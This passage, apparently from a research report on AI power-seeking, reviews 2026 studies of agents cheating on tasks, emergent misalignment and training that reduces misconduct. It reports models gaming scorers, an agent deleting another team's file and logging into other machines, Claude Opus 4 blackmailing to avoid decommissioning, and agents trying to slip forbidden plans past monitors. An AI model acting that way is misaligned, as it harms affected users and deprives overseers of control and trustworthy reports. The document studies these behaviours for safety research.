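If the models overstepped only when they couldn't otherwise pass, the researchers would still need to know whether this was specific to hacking tests. They could give the same model an impossible deadline in accounting or in scheduling a laboratory's computers. A model that overstepped in all of these settings would have a general tendency to put the task before other people's limits, even if it had no interest in power for its own sake. The researchers could also forbid one way of overstepping and see whether the model tried another, which would test the objection that clear instructions only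 block one shortcut at a time. Running all the tests with and without other agents would show how much those agents contributed to the behavior.

The agents might recognise the copy as a test, so the researchers would have to compare runs in which the agents voiced suspicion with runs in which they didn't. They would also need the model behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. So METR could read what the model's agents had written but couldn't test the model in a different situation.

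## How behaviour changes with training

To find out how much training affects behaviour, researchers have to compare differently trained models in the same setting. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing such a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent.

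| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here means using a shortcut to satisfy the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. An agent might tamper with the scorer, reach its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or cross a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The laboratory's scheduler did something similar when it logged in to another group's machines.

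The individual figures are rough because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by chance. Models from the same company also differ a great deal. Google's range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so how careful a company is doesn't fully explain the differences.

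It is harder to tell which part of a model's training makes the difference, because the models in the tracker differ in size, training text and how their developers rewarded them afterwards, all at once. Ability may also matter. An agent that can't find a proper way to free up space has more reason to delete somebody's file, just as the agents that looked for ways to cheat in July usually had impossible tasks. A very capable model might also recognise the test, or cheat without anyone noticing. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

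### What cheating reveals about power-seeking

An agent that alters its own test score oversteps its limits, but it gains only a pass mark, which is of little use for anything else. It hasn't sought power, because it hasn't gained resources, access or influence. Gray Swan lists cheating under "loss of control", and AISI counts any action that goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Both measure whether a model oversteps, which is only half of this report's definition of power-seeking.

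A low rate of overstepping in tests is more informative about power-seeking than a high one. A model that almost never oversteps will almost never seek power beyond what people allow, provided the test scenarios resemble the situations in which it could. A model that cheats in half its runs might be cheating only to finish quickly. To learn whether it also seeks access, researchers would have to check what it takes when it cheats and whether it keeps what it took after the task ends.

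The scores also do not rank the models from good character to bad. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest, but they were among the strongest on the tracker's test of resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

How often a model cheats also depends on whether it sees other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent did so when they saw that the cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem, where they could see no teammates' work, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent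 of agents that had started with an empty record.

This makes it harder to infer a fixed disposition from the tracker. These agents received no further training between the two problems, yet how they behaved on the second depended on what they had seen during the first. A company that chose a model because it cheated in 1 per cent of solo runs could find that a team of a hundred copies cheats much more often.

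### How narrow training can have broad effects

Training can spread misconduct more permanently. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples often start to behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, if developers trained the laboratory's scheduler further on a few thousand morning reports that conceal failed jobs, it might become dishonest about failed jobs and also behave badly on questions unrelated to scheduling.

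Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, since a model gets much worse on some questions than on others. They tried several learning schedules on one set of bad examples, looking for a version of the model that learned the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong case of one.

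The model's internal activity on a test question before the bad training helped predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions. So the damage seems to depend on what the model had already learned as well as on the bad examples.

These results fit the view of Marks and colleagues that later training selects among characters a model knows from human text. A model that learns to hide failed jobs may become more like a dishonest employee, who would also lie about other things. The results are harder to explain if the model has learned only which actions earn reward, because nobody rewarded it for bad answers to the unrelated questions. But they don't require characters. The training may simply move the whole network in one direction, making many different answers worse.

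Developers rarely train a commercial model to misbehave on purpose, but they can do so by accident if a flawed task rewards cheating. Faisal reports that, in research by Anthropic, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. If that is common, a bug in one programming exercise could affect how a model behaves in unrelated work, such as managing a company's bank account.

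Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to make language models more ruthless because search finds whatever earns reward. It could also make them more ruthless if learned cheating spreads to other behaviour through the character that cheating implies. A model might then misbehave even where it gains nothing, whereas Byrnes's account predicts cheating where it earns reward. The remedy would also differ, because developers may be able to repair the model's character with a modest amount of training that implies a better one.

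### Teaching a model why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible reasons why Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed people in tests in 2025. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake. Its training in useful skills might have caused the behaviour as a side effect. Or the training in good conduct might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text.

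Researchers think a gap in training was mostly to blame for the Claude 4 models' behaviour in a blackmail test. Nearly all of the models' conduct training consisted of conversations without tools, whereas the test gave the model access to a company's email account. Without guidance for that situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, where a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the model had been planning to protect a goal, there is no obvious reason why the name would have affected its behaviour.

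Kutasov and colleagues then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests. The tests tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Tokens, the unit in the table, are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of examples in which the AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
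| A similar amount, with more reasoning about ethics and values in the examples | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of those fuller examples | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The second row is surprising. Each of roughly 10,000 examples showed an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the tests, yet the misconduct rate fell by only a third. Adding the reasons to the examples reduced it far more. The advice examples were less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, but they were about 28 times as efficient for the amount of text used.

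The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. Both versions of the training covered the same subject, so the benefit can't have come just from mentioning ethics.

The advice training changed whether a model pursued blackmail, but not whether it recognised that blackmail could be useful. Models that chose blackmail in the original test often gave a textbook instrumental reason: their goal was to serve American interests, and "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". After the training, a model in the same situation still listed blackmail as its first option and wrote that it might prevent the shutdown. It then rejected blackmail as a violation of its values and concluded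 that the company's new leaders were entitled to change direction.

In terms of Carlsmith's account, the model had become more averse to the means while still seeing where they led. That is encouraging, but the test can't show that the model would refuse to save itself by technical means, because it had none available. When the model considered doing so, it noted that it had access only to email. It also said that a conflict with its goals gave it no licence for unethical resistance, so it might well have refused anyway.

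Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model predicts about AI systems in general, before it is trained as an assistant. They trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, some showed an AI setting boundaries or handling criticism calmly, and none were about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

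These results are some of the best evidence that a model's conduct depends on the people and machines it has read about. They also count against the view that the drive for power comes from skill at planning, because nobody made the models worse at planning. Fiction alone is not enough, however, since a company could not safely trust its email to a model that still blackmails people 19 per cent of the time.

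### Whether better conduct carries over to new situations

Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never used blackmail in the original evaluation. For Haiku 4.5 itself, this is weak evidence of better character, because Anthropic had trained it, like Sonnet 4.5, on invented scenarios with the same structure as the evaluation.

After training on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which never trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that training on test-like cases lowered the misconduct rate on the tests without improving results on separate, automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without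 making it much rarer overall.

Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this pattern of good behaviour in the situations the trainers checked and different behaviour elsewhere. But the models trained on advice, documents and stories also improved a lot in situations very unlike their training, which shouldn't have happened if training could only adjust a model's surface behaviour. The improvement doesn't answer their point that a superintelligence would have much wider options, but no test on present models could.

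Training an AI to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, while narrow training in good conduct may hardly spread at all. Perhaps this is because some examples reveal more about the AI's motives than others. An AI that declines to blackmail someone might be honest or timid, or might have noticed that it was being tested. An AI that explains why blackmail would be wrong leaves fewer possible motives. The same reasoning would explain why deliberate wrongdoing spreads, since few admirable characters do it. This is a guess, but developers could test it by training on refusals that differ only in the motive they reveal.

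Researchers have also trained models specifically to avoid seeking power. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misconduct in small open models. They defined power-seeking as taking covert or harmful actions for a "gratuitous advantage", which is close to the narrow sense of the term. The benchmarks included MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games that offer chances to gain power or do harm, and InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025).

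The agents' score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that their method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

For power-seeking, the best method closed 41 per cent of the gap between a model's starting benchmark score and a perfect score, enough to raise a score of 0.5 to about 0.7. For other failures, the figure ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96 per cent for cheating, with deception at 82 per cent. These figures don't show that power-seeking is harder to remove than cheating, because Chen and colleagues used different models for the two.

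The gains on power-seeking carried over to games that the agents had never seen and to a model 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its conduct training. Using about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap across all ten failures combined. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72 per cent.

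Measured misconduct is therefore quite easy to reduce, at least in models like these. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs something to measure, so it can't work on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI agents could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned system was safe, even if none of the agents meant to deceive them. Some agents in Chen's study did try to deceive, and a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including efforts to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. None of those 39 attempts produced a method the study reports.

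The most important gap concerns reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of the documents and advice survived further reinforcement learning, and even grew. But that training used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it was unlikely to undo them. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence that skills training played no part in the original blackmail. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Neither study therefore tests Byrnes's prediction.

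Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating. A direct test would be to reward two copies of a well-behaved model for months of difficult work, using graders that cheating could fool for only one copy. If only the copy with fallible graders became dishonest, developers would know to fix the graders. If both did, Byrnes's worry would look much more serious.

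### What differences within one kind can prove

All the models in Gray Swan's table have a non-human origin and can plan, at least inside the software that runs them as agents. If belonging to either of these kinds were enough to make a system overstep whenever doing so helped, the models should have cheated at similar rates, and 3 million tokens of advice should not have been able to cut misconduct from 22 to about 1 per cent. The broad senses of "cognitive kind" can't explain these differences, because they don't distinguish between the models.

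Cognitive kind could still affect power-seeking even if behaviour varies widely among models of the same kind. Sex affects height, although some men are half a metre taller than others, which is far more than the average difference between men and women. Similarly, skill at planning might make every model more likely to overstep, while training determines how far that tendency is suppressed. Omohundro said that the drives he described would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them, and developers have plainly been trying to do so. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that power-seeking is inevitable in present systems, but they are compatible with the idea that it occurs when nobody prevents it.

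The results also fit Boudry's comparison with breeding. Developers measured misconduct and changed their training to reduce it, and later models behaved better on the tests. Müller and his co-authors would point out that this can go wrong, as with Sonnet 4.5, where selecting for good test results produced a model that was mainly good at passing the test.

Researchers have so far compared language models only with other language models, so these comparisons do not measure how much power-seeking depends on a system's cognitive kind. None of the studies includes a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning alone from a random starting point, or a system able to overpower the people testing it.

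A fair comparison would match two groups of agents for ability and put them in the same simulated world. One group would first learn from human text, and the other would learn only from reward. Within each group, half the agents would train with supervisors who caught every unauthorised action, and half with supervisors who missed most of them. The researchers would then give all the agents a new task, with a useful password within reach and nobody watching.

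If planning skill matters most, most agents in all four groups should take the password. If starting from human text protects people, the agents that did so should take it less often, whichever supervisors they had. If past rewards matter most, the agents with strict supervisors should leave it alone, whether or not they started from human text. Byrnes would expect the agents without human text to be ruthless even after strict supervision, because no supervisor can cover every situation in advance.

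The researchers should repeat the comparison as the agents become more capable. If weak agents with strict supervisors rarely took the password, but stronger ones took it more and more often until training made hardly any difference, that would be good evidence for the classic argument, even though training mattered a great deal at first. For now, the simulated world would have to be simple, perhaps a game with machines to run and locked rooms to open, because agents that have never read human text can't yet do most of the work that language models do.
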